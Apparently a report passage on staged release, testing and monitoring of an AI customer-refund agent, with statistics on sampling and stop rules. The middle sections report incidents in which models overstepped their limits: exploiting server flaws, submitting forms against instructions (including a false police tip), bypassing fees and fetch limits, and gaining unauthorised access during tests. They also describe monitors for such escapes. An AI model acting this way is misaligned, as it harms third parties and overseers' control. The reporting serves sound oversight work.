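| Randomised comparison | Chance decides whether the agent or staff handle each customer | Whether the agent does better or worse than staff on the same mix of requests | More faults, complaints or disputed charges than staff by a margin fixed in advance |
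| Full use | The agent handles everything, with review | Rare faults, and changes over time | The limits set for monitoring |

Running the agent beside staff doesn't affect customers, but the two need to be compared carefully. Staff get about 13% of requests wrong and the agent 11%. If their mistakes are independent, exactly one of them will be wrong in about 21% of requests, or nearly 500 a week. A supervisor has to decide who was right in at least a sample of these. This stage also can't test a whole conversation, because once the agent asks a question that the employee didn't ask, the customer's real answers are no longer useful.

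A 5% share is about 500 requests a month. If the agent made some mistake in 1% of requests, the shop would have a 99% chance of seeing it within the month. A month with no mistakes would only rule out mistake rates above about 0.6%, so this stage adds little evidence about the 0.1% limit. Its main benefit is limiting the damage. The 5% also needs to be chosen at random, because results from only the simple requests won't carry over to the rest.

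The randomised comparison is the fairest test against staff, because chance makes the two groups of requests alike. Assigning by customer instead of by message keeps someone who writes twice in the same group. If the agent with its reviewers succeeds 94.3% of the time and staff 87%, a supervisor would need to grade about 250 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the agent with its reviewers succeeded only 89% of the time, as the agent does alone, the supervisor would need about 4,100 in each group. The comparison also picks up effects that none of the shop's graders measure, such as customers writing again because they didn't understand the answer.

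The shop should write down its conditions for stopping the release before it starts, for the same reason that it set its pass thresholds before testing. With the identity check in the code, a single refund to the wrong person is enough to stop the release, whatever the error rate, because it means the check is broken or someone has found a way around it. Stopping means sending all requests back to staff, which works only while the shop still employs enough of them.

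#### What organisations do

Some companies have built tests only after people were using their agents. Anthropic first improved its coding agent, Claude Code, through quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It later added tests, first for narrow matters such as concise answers and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering. It now combines these tests with monitoring of live use, randomised comparisons between versions and user research. The team behind the app-building agent Bolt also started its tests after the agent was in wide use, and took three months to build the testing system. Early release suits a coding agent better than a refund agent, because a coding agent's user can usually undo a bad change.

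Huo and colleagues offer organisations a checklist for putting an agent into a core business process. Before release, a team should run complete workflows in an environment that mirrors the real one, and settle which of the agent's decisions a person will review beforehand, which afterwards and which not at all. During release, it should set alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, have experts read a regular sample of trajectories, and link each user complaint to the record of the run behind it. The advice is sensible and draws on research on testing and debugging agents, but they don't report a trial of whether organisations that follow it have fewer failures.

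### A false police tip that took 72 days to find

Anthropic's experience shows how long an agent's mistake can go unnoticed. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes cases in which its Claude models did things on real websites that they shouldn't have. The cases fell into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, working around a token or fee that protected data, and using link shorteners to get past limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

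Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes individual cases in more detail. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the same server and used that flaw to finish the calculation there. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

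Anthropic attributes most of the cases to persistence, meaning that when a model can't complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. If the refund shop adds gates to its tools, it has to watch for this too, since the model might try to work around them.

In the best-known case, no code blocked the model from submitting forms. On July 18, Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, though the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything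 destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. Blocking all form submissions in code would have stopped the tip even though nobody had foreseen it.

The police system had marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to* (2026). The police, who hadn't known about the tip until then, called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

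Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact. They come from evaluations and internal use, so they don't indicate how often customers' agents do such things. They do show that an evaluation with live internet access is a kind of release, in which the agent's permissions need limiting and its actions need monitoring. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards work. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that new tools for detecting and blocking such actions stopped every reported case in Anthropic's tests. Because Anthropic already knew about those cases, the tests don't show how the tools would handle a new kind of misstep or how much legitimate work they would block.

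### Finding faults after release

Anthropic has also had to search its old records for earlier incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, one of which recorded the fourth incident, from January 2026. The company noticed the gap only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

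It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude read those in a second pass and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Filtering with simple rules before a careful reading makes a search of that size practical, but the reader sees only what the rules flag, and neither step can find anything in records that the search leaves out.

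Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that works during the run instead of afterwards. A classifier checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags either, the monitor blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

The refund shop can split its monitoring similarly. Code can scan every live run for a missing eligibility check and raise an alert immediately. A person has to look for faults that code can't recognise, such as an invented promise, but can read only a sample of the runs. That sample has to include requests the agent was confident about, because those never go to human review.

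Suppose a supervisor grades 100 randomly chosen requests each week, and the shop stops the agent if 13 or more are faulty (a success rate of 87% or less). If the true success rate of the agent and its reviewers is 94.3%, the chance of a false stop is about 0.5% in any week and about 20% over a year. If the success rate suddenly dropped to 80%, the shop would have a 97% chance of stopping the agent in the first week.

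The same sample is a poor way to find rare faults. If the agent makes a particular mistake in one request out of 1,000, the supervisor needs about seven weeks to have a better-than-even chance of seeing an example. By then the agent will have made the mistake with about 16 customers. Complaints may reveal it sooner if customers can tell that something went wrong and the shop makes it easy to report.

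### Which changes require new tests

Pan and colleagues say that when a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow changes, the team should record the change and retest whatever it affects. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three levels of work, which the shop can apply as follows:

| What changes | Example | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about costs, reviewers or the target | Reviews take four minutes instead of two | Recalculate from the saved results |
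| The success rule or a grader | Every reply must now say when the money will arrive | Grade the saved runs again, if they recorded what the new grader needs |
| The agent, its tools or the kind of request | A new model version, a 14-day limit instead of 30, or customers in another country | Run the agent again |

If the recalculation leads the shop to choose a new confidence threshold after seeing the held-out results, the shop needs new held-out cases to validate that threshold.

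Rerunning everything for each small edit would be expensive, so the shop can keep a set of cases that the agent should always pass and run those cases after every change. Anthropic recommends running such a set continuously, to catch drift, and adding cases from harder sets once the agent passes them reliably. Continuous runs can also reveal an unannounced change to a rented model, but they can't reveal a change in the customers, such as the wave of unwanted gifts in January, so the shop needs the weekly sample of live requests for that.

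An agent that learns from experience makes this harder, because each update produces a version that the release tests never covered. Huo and colleagues advise teams to turn lessons from live runs into new instructions, memories or tools for the agent, and then check that it improves on similar tasks. Pan and colleagues would treat every update that an agent keeps as a repair with its own version number. The team would have to qualify each one again, and a person would confirm the consequential ones. To do this, the shop can let the agent propose changes to its own instructions but allow only the team to put them into use.
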